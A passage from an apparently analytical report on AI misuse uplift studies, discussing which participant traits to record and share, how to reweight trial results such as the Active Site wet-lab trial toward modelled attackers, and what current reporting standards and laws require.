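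Task-specific experience meets both conditions easily. Someone who has kept cells alive before has a head start, and many of the safety policies describe experience. Education is probably a worse predictor than hands-on practice, but data holders should share it anyway, because developers often describe attackers by their degrees and none of the policies that Zhang collected specifies hours at a laboratory bench.

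Researchers should also record and share participants' AI proficiency. It probably matters mainly in the AI arm, which makes it a likely effect modifier. Analysts can use Zhang's tiers to describe attackers' proficiency, but nearly all the volunteers in a novice study will be in the lowest tier, so researchers need finer divisions within it. No weighting of such a sample can represent an attacker who retrains a model. Researchers don't need to record skill at getting round safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, if they give participants models without these filters, as Hong and colleagues did. Programming experience probably matters for hacking and computational biology but hardly for pipetting, so whether to share it depends on the task.

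Reasoning scores meet the first condition but do less well on the second. In the Active Site trial, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly double the odds of completing the cell culture task, but the researchers found no sign that it changed the odds ratio for AI access. The uplift in percentage points could still differ. As a rough illustration, if AI access raises an average scorer's chance of success from 55.3% to 68.8% (the overall rates in the trial), the same odds ratio would raise the chance for someone two standard deviations above average from about 82% to 89%. That is a gain of 7 points instead of 13.5. However, no policy in Zhang's collection specifies a reasoning score for attackers. An analyst could assume that attackers are unusually clever, and scores grouped into two or three broad bands would be enough to test that guess.

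### Age, sex and ethnicity

None of the attacker descriptions that Zhang collected mentions age, sex or ethnicity, and there is no obvious reason why sex or ethnicity would change how much two equally skilled people gain from a model. Sharing these traits also makes participants easier to recognise. Two sexes, five age bands and seven ethnic categories make 70 combinations, so a trial of 150 people would have about two people per combination on average, even before the data holder adds any data on skills.

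The argument for recording demographics is that they may stand in for unmeasured traits, as age might for work experience or manual skill. *Regression-based estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects* (2021) notes that the key effect modifiers are typically a small subset of the covariates, but analysts probably need many others to make trial participants comparable with the target population. This argument is strong in medicine, where the ages and sexes of the target population are often known. For attackers, the analyst would have to guess the demographics and then assume that age is related to manual skill in the same way as among volunteers. Even among volunteers the relationship may be unusual, since a 45-year-old who is free for four hours every weekday for eight weeks may not be typical of that age.

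A data holder can measure how much these fields affect the results without releasing the fields themselves. It can reweight the results with and without them, for several assumed mixes of attackers, and publish the differences. If age matters, the data holder could then release it in two or three broad bands.

### Measuring the same thing in every study

*Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to measure AI literacy and domain expertise before assigning participants to arms. Active Site gave its baseline surveys at the fifth session, after the AI arm had used the models for four sessions. It gave the reasoning test at the end, and 26 of the 153 participants, presumably including most of those who had left, didn't take it. Eight weeks of laboratory work probably didn't change anyone's reasoning much, but without the missing scores an outsider can't check whether weaker reasoners were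 more likely to drop out.

Self-rated AI skill shifts more easily. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group of American adults did a short exercise, playing the part of a language model in training. Afterwards they rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 in the control group, a difference of more than half a standard deviation. Active Site gave everyone an AI course before assignment, so the course doesn't bias the comparison between arms, but an analyst has to know whether proficiency was measured before or after it. Otherwise they might match an attacker who has had no such practice with a volunteer who has.

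People may also misjudge their own ability. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), a small classroom study with no control group, found a mismatch between students' perceived and objective competence. This is weak evidence about uplift studies, but it favours giving participants a short performance test, such as spotting and correcting an error in a model's answer, over asking them how skilled they feel.

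If each study uses its own test, "advanced AI user" will mean something different in each. Studies can avoid this by using the same instruments and publishing their questionnaires and the rules that turn answers into categories, neither of which reveals anything about a participant. Without clear rules, people can easily be put in the wrong category. For example, one of Zhang's own example attackers is a radicalised graduate researcher with little experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces. Zhang puts this person in the second tier of technical sophistication, which is for people who deploy and control their own models, but the first tier fits the taxonomy's definitions better.

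The categories also need to be fine enough to separate the attackers that people worry about, since outsiders can merge categories later but not split them. A covariate with only "degree" and "no degree" puts Anthropic's science graduate in the same group as Microsoft's expert with a doctorate. Chan and colleagues expect specialists in adjacent fields to use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge, and specialists in the relevant field to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A better education covariate would distinguish no degree, a first degree and a doctorate, and record whether the subject was relevant, adjacent or neither. For practical skill, studies could use Zhang's tiers and record whether someone can follow a protocol, plan an approach, or carry it out and troubleshoot alone.

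### When a study never recorded a covariate

If a few participants skip a question, an analyst can estimate their answers from similar people in the same trial, but not if the researchers never asked anyone. Steingrimsson, Barker and colleagues (2023), in *Systematically missing data in causally interpretable meta-analysis*, call a covariate systematically missing when some trials in a collection recorded it and others recorded it for no one. They work out when analysts can still combine the trials to estimate the average effect in a target population, and propose three estimators, which performed well in simulations. They applied the estimators to two large lung cancer screening trials, using a national health survey for the target population.

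Suppose one uplift study recorded both laboratory experience and AI proficiency, and a second recorded only laboratory experience. An analyst could use the first study to estimate how uplift changes with proficiency among people with similar laboratory experience, then apply that pattern to the second. This is reasonable if both studies tested the same model on similar tasks, but the analyst would be guessing if one tested attack planning and the other pipetting. It would be simpler to leave AI proficiency out of both analyses or to drop the second study, but the first option leaves any bias that adjusting for proficiency would have corrected, and the second loses that study's participants.

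Outsiders can't borrow information about a covariate from other studies if none of them recorded it, so a short list of characteristics that every study records would be more useful to them than a long list that differs each time. Researchers can sometimes ask participants later for fixed facts, such as which degree they held when they joined, but they can't test afterward how well participants used AI before the study.

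### Traits that studies can hardly measure

One objection is that these characteristics don't capture how attackers differ from study volunteers. Attackers intend harm, accept the risk of prison or infection, and have to hide their work, while volunteers are paid to do a legal task under supervision. If those differences determine how much AI helps, matching on degrees and pipetting experience gives a precise estimate that doesn't apply to attackers.

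Gupta and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by giving each participant a persona with a life history, a path to radicalisation and a set of motives, and by having specialists estimate how likely security forces would be to stop the attacker at each phase of the plan. Role play can change what people write, but it doesn't expose them to an attacker's risks. The specialists judged a written plan, so their estimates don't measure how secretive its author would be.

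Reweighted results from volunteers can sometimes apply to attackers, even if none of the volunteers is malicious. *Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results* (2019) distinguishes the variables that determine who enters an experiment from those that determine how much the treatment changes people's outcomes. It is enough to adjust for all the variables of either kind, or for any other set that, once adjusted for, leaves the size of the effect unrelated to being in the experiment. Malice clearly affects who volunteers, but an analyst can ignore it if malicious and harmless people with the same recorded traits gain equally from AI. Equal gains are plausible for a contained task such as growing cells, but less so for months of secret work, where an attacker who can't consult colleagues might rely on a model more, or might avoid it for fear that its developer is watching.

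An analyst can still calculate how much such a trait would have to affect uplift to change a decision. Suppose the trait adds d points to the uplift of people who have it, and the proportion who have it is a among attackers and v among volunteers with the same recorded traits. Leaving it out makes the reweighted uplift too low by d × (a − v) points, or too high if the result is negative. If 80% of attackers but only 20% of volunteers would take serious risks, a − v is 0.6. Correcting for this would bring the earlier estimate of 19 points below the developer's 15-point threshold only if risk-takers gained at least 6.7 points less from AI than equally experienced people who avoid risk. This calculation ignores sampling error, which was large in that example.

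*Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) addresses a somewhat easier case, in which the trial recorded the trait and only its distribution in the target population is unknown. Reasoning scores are an example, so the analyst can estimate d from the participant records and has to guess only a. This is another reason to share the scores in bands.

The objection applies less to comparisons between uplift studies, because all their participants are volunteers. If one study finds an uplift of 5 points among beginners and another finds 15 among graduates, malice is unlikely to explain the gap. An analyst with both sets of records could reweight the beginners' study towards its more educated participants, if it has any, and see how much of the 10-point difference remains.

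## What can an outsider compute from the published tables of a real trial?

An outsider can do some reweighting of the Active Site trial from the paper alone, but only for one outcome. The trial ran for 39 sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 77 people in the AI arm could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two tasks were pipetting, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA.

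| Task | Succeeded with AI (of 77) | Succeeded without AI (of 76) | Uplift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Pipetting | 63 | 59 | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| RNA measurement | 8 | 5 | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

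On the main outcome, 5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even that difference has an interval that just includes zero. Hong and colleagues also published curves of success over time, so an outsider can see how the arms would have compared under a shorter deadline. Half the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, and half the control arm by day 45.

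These results come from mid-2025 models, and models have advanced greatly since. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly written prompts much better. Reweighting changes only the mix of people in the sample, so it can't show how they would have done with newer models.

### What the paper reports about participants

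For each arm, the paper gives the average age, the number of people by sex, ethnicity, education and field of study, and average scores on several questionnaires. The most useful is a biology experience score from 0 to 30, the sum of five subscores from 0 to 6 for pipetting, cell culture, cloning, virus production and RNA measurement. The control arm averaged 4.4 and the AI arm 5.0. The other questionnaires measured attitudes to language models, confidence in one's own abilities, and perfectionism.

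These one-way tables leave out success, but they contain some information about dropout. Hong and colleagues printed each table twice, once for all 153 participants and once for the 128 who met the attendance requirement, generally at least 35 sessions. An outsider can compare the two versions and find that in the control arm, all 7 people with a bachelor's or master's degree met the requirement, and in the AI arm, 13 of 15 did.

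The field-of-study table is less helpful because it puts all science and technology subjects, 88% of the sample, in one category. The important distinction for this purpose is between biology and everything else. The text reports that 50% studied biological sciences and 32% studied other sciences or technology, but only for the two arms combined. Those figures add up to 82%, not 88%, and an outsider can't explain the difference without the rules for assigning people to categories.

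The paper lists no participant dataset. Its data availability section links to an appendix to the preregistration and to the statistical analysis plan, and a separate section links to the analysis code and the program that assigned participants to arms. There appears to be no journal version with a fuller statement. Hong and colleagues say the code comes with instructions for reproducing the analyses, but they don't mention any real or synthetic records to run it on. They also say that the trial meets CONSORT 2025, a reporting guideline for randomised trials that has an item on data sharing, and that an advisory board assessed the ethical risks of publishing. They don't explain why no dataset is listed, though privacy is an obvious possible reason, since a few of the ethnic categories contain only one person.

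Rodriguez and colleagues got participants' records for their reanalysis, but two of the four had connections to the original project. The original paper acknowledges one for help with the study's design and operations, and the other for comments on the manuscript.

### Reweighting cell culture by biology experience

The paper's subgroup analyses contain the only published link between participants' traits and their success. For cell culture, Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of AI access varied with biology experience, self-reported experience with language models, and reasoning scores. They also tested the number of YouTube searches, but participants made those searches after they were assigned to an arm, so an analyst can't use that number for weighting.

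For each trait, the paper gives an interaction ratio, the factor by which the odds ratio for AI access changes when the trait rises by one standard deviation. The ratio for biology experience is 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 1.36. The overall odds ratio for cell culture is (53/24) / (42/34), or about 1.79. The estimated odds ratio for people one standard deviation more experienced than average is therefore 1.79 × 0.68, or about 1.2. Replacing 0.68 with the ends of its interval gives 0.6 and 2.4.

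An outsider who wants percentage points also needs to know how experience changes success within each arm, which the paper reports. Each additional standard deviation of experience multiplied the odds of success by 1.21 in the control arm and by 0.82 in the AI arm. Applying these factors to each arm's overall odds gives the following estimates.

| Biology experience | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
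|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average (score about 0) | 50.5% | 72.9% | 22.4 points |
| Average (score about 5) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 points |
| One standard deviation above average (score about 9) | 59.9% | 64.4% | 4.5 points |

If an analyst believed that half of the attackers resembled the participants in the middle row and half resembled those in the bottom row, the reweighted uplift would be the average of 13.6 and 4.5, or about 9 points.

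The calculation treats each arm's overall success rate as the rate for someone with average experience. This adds an error of only a fraction of a percentage point here, because experience had a weak effect. The calculation also assumes that every extra point of experience multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, which is harder to defend because the scores are bunched near zero and few people scored 9.

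The interval from 0.6 to 2.4 is also too narrow, because it treats the overall odds ratio of 1.79 as exact. If the errors in the two estimates are roughly independent, combining them widens the interval to about 0.5 to 3.2. The uplift for the more experienced group is 4.5 percentage points, with an interval from about −18 to 27. So the trial can't rule out that AI made these people worse at cell culture, or that it helped them twice as much as the average participant.

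Hong and colleagues accurately conclude that their analyses identified no subgroups with substantially different effects, but this doesn't mean that the uplift is 13.6 points for everybody. The table also isn't evidence that beginners gain most, because an interaction ratio this far from 1 would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time if experience made no difference. Analysts can best use the estimates in a sensitivity analysis, to see whether a decision would change if the uplift for experienced attackers were 5 points or 25.

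The same arithmetic works for experience with language models, where the interaction ratio is 0.57. This gives an odds ratio of about 1.0 for people one standard deviation above average, which would mean AI access made no difference to them. But none of the baseline tables shows how this kind of experience was distributed, so an outsider can't tell whether one standard deviation is, for example, the difference between weekly and daily use.

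Multiplying the two ratios would also be a mistake. For someone one standard deviation above average in both biology and AI experience, 1.79 × 0.68 × 0.57 gives 0.7, which would suggest that AI access is harmful. The paper reports a separate ratio for each trait. If people with more biology experience also tended to use AI more, the two ratios partly measure the same thing, and multiplying them counts the overlap twice. Even if the traits were unrelated, their combined effect might not be the product of their separate effects.

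### Why the main outcome can't be reweighted

Hong and colleagues ran subgroup analyses only for cell culture because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. For the main outcome, an outsider knows that four people succeeded with AI and five without it, but knows nothing else about them.

An analyst might want the uplift for people with at least a bachelor's degree, roughly the attacker in Anthropic's policy. Among participants who stated their education, the AI arm had 15 graduates and the control arm had 7. Any number of the four people who succeeded in the AI arm, and of the five in the control arm, could have been graduates. The uplift among graduates could therefore be anywhere from −71 percentage points (none of 15 against 5 of 7) to 27 (4 of 15 against none of 7). For cell culture, so many people succeeded that the education table leaves the full range from −100 to 100 possible.

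An analyst could apply the interaction ratio of 0.68 from cell culture to the other two core tasks, but would have to assume that experience changes the value of AI in the same way for all three. Hong and colleagues report that the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for cloning. Someone with more biology experience might have noticed such errors, in which case experience would increase the uplift in cloning even if it reduced the uplift in cell culture.

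### What the participant records would add

With the records, an analyst could estimate the effects of biology and AI experience together, and check whether the two traits tended to occur in the same people. About half of the average biology score comes from pipetting, so the ratio of 0.68 may apply more to people who had used a pipette than to people who had grown cells. The analyst could instead use the cell culture subscore, which the records presumably contain and which is closer to the skill in question, although the arms averaged only 0.5 and 0.6 out of 6 on it.

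The analyst could also drop the assumption that each point of experience has the same effect, for instance by comparing people who scored zero with everyone else. They could adjust for chance differences between the arms too. For example, twelve people in the AI arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the control arm. Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant imbalance in education overall, but an analyst who gives graduates extra weight will want their share to be the same in both arms.

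Participant records would also let outsiders reweight the results for the other tasks, but participants could choose which tasks to work on and had to succeed with cells before starting virus production. Part of any uplift in virus production may therefore come from AI helping people reach that task.

The records would be less useful for comparing AI models, because the trial randomized only whether someone had AI access. People in the AI arm chose freely among three companies' models, and GPT-5 became available to them only on 7 August. If the people who preferred one company's models did better, that might be because the models were better or because those people were more skilled.

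Reweighting could not show how much AI helps experts, because the two-week limit on hands-on experience excluded them and no participant reported having a doctorate. An outsider could use the 22 graduates to estimate uplift very imprecisely for attackers with a science degree, but not for the doctorate-level experts mentioned in Microsoft's policy.

Only 127 of the 153 participants took the reasoning test, which was given at the end of the study. Their average score was about 115, one standard deviation above the general population's 100, so an analyst might want to reweight towards people of ordinary reasoning ability. The published odds ratios allow a rough estimate. For someone who scores 100, the cell culture uplift is about 16 percentage points if the analyst starts from the success rates of all 153 participants. It is about 23 points if they start from the rates of the 128 people who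 met the attendance requirement, which may be closer to those of the test-takers. With the participant records, an analyst could calculate the test-takers' actual success rates, but would still have no scores for the other 26 people.

### Do nine successes make reweighting pointless?

A sceptic could object to reweighting this trial because only nine people completed the core tasks. Active Site warns in its own summary of the trial that, with about 6% succeeding, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes in the AI arm would have changed the uplift from −1.4 points to +1.2.

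Weighting makes this worse. In the invented example with laboratory experience, each experienced participant counted 3.5 times. If one of the four successful people in the AI arm had that weight, they would add about 4.5 percentage points to the arm's success rate, compared with 1.3 for an unweighted person. Hong and colleagues calculate that even without weights, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Releasing the records would therefore not help much with the main outcome.

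Other outcomes give much more information. Cell culture had 95 successes, and the five tasks together had 279. After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. The model allows for differences in skill between participants and pulls the estimated effect of AI on each task towards the average across tasks, which steadies the estimates for tasks that few people finished. They estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). An outsider with the records could add participants' traits to this model. Five results from one person give less information than one result from each of five people, but more than a single rare success.

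Partial progress provides even more data. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, from starting each task to completing it. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm completed the step. They then modelled the furthest step each person reached, which uses the results of people who failed as well as those who succeeded. The estimated probability that AI access helped people get further was 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

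An analyst who reweights these data can estimate how far attackers might get. To estimate whether they would finish, the analyst would also have to assume that AI multiplies the odds of getting past every step by about the same factor. The cloning results give some reason to doubt this assumption. In the AI arm, 28.6% reached the intermediate milestone of one nearly correct product, compared with 23.7% in the control arm, but fewer people in the AI arm completed the task.

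Steps are also harder to score than finished products, as the recount by Rodriguez and colleagues showed. The original coding counted people as having chosen the right cloning materials even if they had also requested wrong pieces of DNA. Among those who began the hands-on work with a sound approach, the recount changes the success rate from 12 in 56 (21%) to 12 in 29 (41%). Calculating the uplift for this step requires scoring the control arm in the same way. An outsider who received only the original step codes would have repeated the error.

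Further trials would add more successes. METR (2026) argues for running such a trial about every six months, and suggests that one could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models come out. Active Site also intends to repeat its study. How much repeats would help with the main outcome depends on how many participants succeed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the experts and forecasters who had predicted the 2025 result to forecast future repeats. Once they knew the 2025 result, their median forecast was that 7% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

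If the 7% forecast is right and the control arm doesn't change, a repeat of the same size would add about ten successes, so it would take eight or nine repeats to reach the 95 that cell culture had in one trial. The forecast may well be too low, because newer models avoid many of the 2025 models' mistakes. The same group's record gives little reason to trust its forecast either way, since Parry and colleagues report that its median forecast for the AI arm in 2025 was 27%.

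Pooling works best when the trials use the same tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found an odds ratio of 4.16 for AI access, with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%, but its participants answered questions and wrote code at a computer. Averaging that with the odds ratio of 1.79 for cell culture would not give a good estimate of AI's effect on either kind of work.

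If Active Site repeats its tasks with similar recruits, the control arms will be the easiest to combine, because none of them involves AI. With five trials, an analyst could use about 380 control participants to estimate how education and experience predict success without a model. The AI arms would each have used different models, so the analyst would have to let the overall effect vary from trial to trial and assume only that participants' traits change it in a similar way each time. That assumption may fail for AI proficiency. If newer models do well with badly written prompts, skilled users will have less of an advantage, and an interaction ratio from 2025 will be out of date.

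## What do other uplift studies disclose, and what do reporting standards ask for?

Active Site published a baseline table for each arm and a few interaction ratios. Most other uplift studies report less, so outsiders can rarely reweight or compare their results.

The first controlled trials on misuse were small. Gupta and colleagues compare their own work for Amazon with earlier studies, including a 2024 RAND trial that compared 15 teams planning biological attacks with and without a language model, a 2024 OpenAI trial of 50 biology experts and 50 students, and several Anthropic trials with at most about 30 participants each. The table adds four later studies, including the hacking trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute.

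| Study | Participants | Covariates described | Main obstacle to reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Type of team | Only 15 teams to weight |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 people | Expert or student | The two groups used different versions of the model |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | 8 to about 30 per trial | Expertise, in one trial | Too few people |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 people | No laboratory experience | Everyone has the same value |
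| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 people | Education, for 10 of them | No link between education and results |
| RAND's hacking trial | 157 people | Novice or technical | Most estimates are imprecise |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people | Eligibility rules | No results by trait and no link to participant records |

Two of these studies, the hacking trial and OpenAI's, gave separate results for more and less expert participants. In OpenAI's study, expert graders scored answers out of ten, and access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for expert participants and 0.25 points for students. An analyst who thought that nine in ten attackers resembled the students would estimate an average gain of 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.88, or about 0.31 points.

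However, OpenAI gave the students the standard GPT-4 and the experts a research version that answered questions the standard one would refuse. Some of the experts' larger gain may come from that version, and anyone who reweighted the results by expertise would wrongly attribute that part to the experts' training. Participant records would not separate the two effects, because no student used the research version.

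### What the recent studies leave out

Amazon's study is by far the largest of these. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered and completed a survey on age, citizenship, military and organisational affiliation, degree status, relevant coursework and experience with language models. The researchers used the answers to check eligibility, and tried to balance the three arms on experience with language models. Amazon or its contractor presumably holds most of the covariates an analyst would want, all collected before anyone used the model. But the paper has no baseline table, no results by trait and no link to participant records.

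Even the number of participants is unclear. The text gives 527, but the group sizes in the results table add up to 531. A difference of four would hardly change the conclusions, but the paper also doesn't report how many participants dropped out, so outsiders can't correct for it.

The missing covariates matter for the paper's main finding, that the model gave material uplift for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model's abilities interact with the kind of knowledge each domain requires. But the participants also differed between domains, since those in the radiological group had to have passed a college course that covered radiation, while those in the nuclear group needed no relevant course. If people with some background get more out of a model, part of the difference in uplift may come from the participants. An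 outsider with the records could compare people with similar coursework and AI experience across the four domains, although the tasks would still differ.

Amazon excluded anyone who had completed a degree in the relevant field, so the records would be less useful to an analyst who starts from Anthropic's description of an attacker with an undergraduate science degree. Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for the exclusion. The stronger one is that most safety frameworks are about whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, and this does not describe experts. They also argue that more skilled participants would have inflated the measured effect by mixing existing ability with help from the model. This is a weak argument because skilled people would have been in every arm, and their ability would have raised scores both with and without the model.

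In one arm of Amazon's study, participants wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Records from this arm would be valuable because each person serves as their own comparison, so an analyst could weight the individual gains directly. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so the gains include any improvement that four more hours of work would have brought anyway, and weighting can't remove it.

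*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Scale AI and SecureBio, studied two groups of novices. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between AI access and internet only. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and knew Python, did coding tasks. Each typically did one task, with or without AI. An outsider can't reweight from one group to the other because the groups did different work.

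The paper gives the education of each of the ten people, from a bachelor's degree in film to a master's in psychology, but not of the 47. It reports results by benchmark, not by person, so an analyst can't use this information for weighting. The label "non-STEM" is also applied loosely, since one of the ten was studying for a computer science degree.

These ten participants gave nearly 400 answers, since the benchmarks had 206 questions and most were assigned to two people. Having that many answers helps in estimating the average effect of AI access, but the sample for any participant trait is still ten. Two of the ten had studied computing, so a reweighted estimate for attackers with a computing background would be based on only those two people.

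The same paper shows why participant records need a codebook explaining what each row and column means. One table gives the share of participants who showed various behaviours, based, according to its caption, on 57 participants. In the AI condition, the shares include 2.6%, 3.9% and 10.4%, which match 2, 3 and 8 out of 77. No total of 57 or fewer fits all three. The researchers may have counted some people more than once, for example once per benchmark. If so, an outsider who treated the 77 entries as separate people would calculate standard errors that are too small.

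*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. It gives enough detail to reconstruct everyone's first attempt. In the internet-only arm, one person failed on the first day, three failed on the second and one finished. In the AI arm, two failed on the second day and three finished. But the paper describes the participants only as employees with no experience of laboratory work, so the reconstructed records contain each person's arm and outcome but no characteristics to weight by.

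The results of the second attempts are inconsistent. One person in the control arm succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two, but the paper reports a total of three. Four of the five people in the AI arm succeeded within two attempts, so the uplift is 40 percentage points if the control total is two, or 20 if it is three. Two lines of participant records would show which figure is correct.

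Reflection's exercise is an extreme case of results that depend on a few people. Ten participants used its Beam model and averaged 0.4, and ten used Kimi K3 and averaged 6.6. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. One person accounts for all of Beam's average and two for all of Kimi's, so any reweighted result would depend on how closely those three resembled the modelled attackers. A 21st participant did not complete the study. An analyst would want to know which model that person had, since counting them as a zero would lower that group's average by about a tenth.

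### Why documentation is thin

Paskov and colleagues interviewed their 16 experts in July and August 2025. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 9 had been published, 4 were under review, and the experts did not expect the other 3 to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. The true share of unpublished studies is probably higher, because the search for interviewees began with published studies and only one person from an AI company agreed to take part, despite several attempts to reach others.

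Published studies can be hard to interpret too. Expert D, one of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed, said that model cards (the documents developers release with a new model) often leave readers unsure what happened in an uplift study. Readers may not learn whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. Paskov and colleagues attribute the gaps to commercial confidentiality, security and the newness of the field. Another interviewee, Expert B, said that a contract can guarantee researchers the right to publish. Their ability to get such a contract depends partly on how much they rely on the developer for access and money.

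Confidentiality and security give a developer an obvious reason not to publish the attack plans that participants wrote. Results by skill level are a harder case, because they show who gains most from the model. But neither concern explains why a paper would leave out how long the sessions lasted or how many people in each arm had a degree. More likely, nobody required the researchers to include this information.

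The interviewees were especially concerned about AI proficiency. Expert L expected a person who had never used generative AI to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. The Scale AI and SecureBio results fit this view. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI averaged 0.25, while language models alone scored 0.49. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the scores were 0.42 and 0.61. Participants who knew how to get the best answers from the models, or when to defer to them, could have done much better.

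That study would be well suited to measuring the effect of proficiency with AI, because its participants seem to have varied widely in it. Some had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts, and the paper describes its biology novices as including expert red teamers, people who test AI models by trying to make them misbehave. If participants with more AI experience gained more than the others, the headline uplift is too high for attackers who are new to both biology and AI. Outsiders can't check this because the paper does not report uplift by AI experience.

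Paskov and colleagues collected several ways of dealing with differences in proficiency, and the choice affects how well outsiders can reweight the results. If researchers admit only people above a certain level, the data include nobody who could represent a less practised attacker. If they train everyone, participants differ less, and the results describe people who have had that training. Randomising separately within each proficiency level keeps the full range of users and balances proficiency across the arms. This is the best choice for reweighting, provided the researchers also share participants' levels.

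*STREAM (ChemBio)*, whose appendix on uplift studies also draws on interviews, notes that some participants may not know they can upload photographs of their experiments and ask a model what went wrong. It adds that others rely on the model too much and forget that they can search the internet. The appendix also warns against training only the AI arm, because the course could teach those participants some biology or chemistry and so exaggerate the uplift. Reweighting can't correct for this effect, since everyone in the AI arm took the course and nobody in the other arm did.

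### What reporting standards ask for

Outsiders could reweight a study's results if a reporting standard required the study to give them its participant records, including those of dropouts, and definitions of the covariates. Most existing standards were written for other purposes, and few require nearly this much.

Under CONSORT 2025, the guideline for randomised trials that Active Site followed, authors should report a table of baseline characteristics for each arm and the number of people who left each arm. They should also state where and how others can access the de-identified participant data, the data dictionary and the statistical code. A working link to these would give an outsider everything needed, but a statement that the data are unavailable also satisfies the data-access item, because CONSORT doesn't require authors to share data. CONSORT-AI, an extension for trials of medical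 AI, adds 14 items on matters such as the version of the algorithm and how people interacted with it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but they cover benchmarks, which a model usually takes by itself. Under these criteria, a report that compares the model with people should describe those people and how the evaluators recruited them. STREAM includes only provisional advice for uplift studies, which is that evaluators should disclose what AI training participants received, how much AI experience they already had, which models they used, and whether safeguards were on. These details would help an outsider judge how much the sample differs from the attackers, but evaluators could comply with one sentence about the average participant.

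STREAM allows developers to leave sensitive details out of the public report if they show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. If developers did this with participant data, the third party could check a reweighted figure, but this alone would not let other analysts calculate their own.

Human baselines are the scores people get on a test without AI, which readers can compare with a model's score. In a 2025 checklist for these baselines, Wei, Paskov and colleagues ask evaluators to describe the people who took the test and encourage them to share anonymised data where they can. These data resemble the records of a control arm, so they can't show how much AI helps each kind of person.

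AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations of AI. It deals mainly with the relationship between evaluator and developer, which is the problem Expert B raised, but an evaluator who is free to publish can still choose to publish only a single average.

### Do the laws reach participant data?

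California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. The law does not mention test participants, so a developer could probably comply by reporting only the overall uplift and the conclusions it drew.

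The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have gone a little further by requiring developers to keep enough detail about their tests for third parties to replicate the procedure. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. Even the original wording would not have been enough for reweighting, which needs past participants' answers and results, because a researcher can replicate a procedure with only the questionnaires, tasks and scoring rules.

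The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists uplift studies as a way to evaluate models. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including evaluation results and random samples of inputs and outputs. For an uplift study, the samples would presumably be extracts from participants' conversations with the model, which don't reveal whether a participant had a degree or had worked in a laboratory. The Commission can also request further information it needs to assess compliance, which might include participant records. Those records would help the regulator, but the public receives at most a summary of the report.

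### The guidelines that ask for participant records

The only one of these documents that tells researchers running uplift studies to share participant records is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. It sets out 33 guidelines and four levels of transparency:

- **Disclosure:** researchers report whether they followed each open-science practice, and how.
- **Sharing:** they deposit the resulting data, code and materials where others can use them.
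- **Verification:** an independent party confirms that the deposit is complete and that the code produces the reported results.
- **Repeatability:** independent researchers repeat the analysis, try other reasonable analyses of the same data, or run the study again with new participants.

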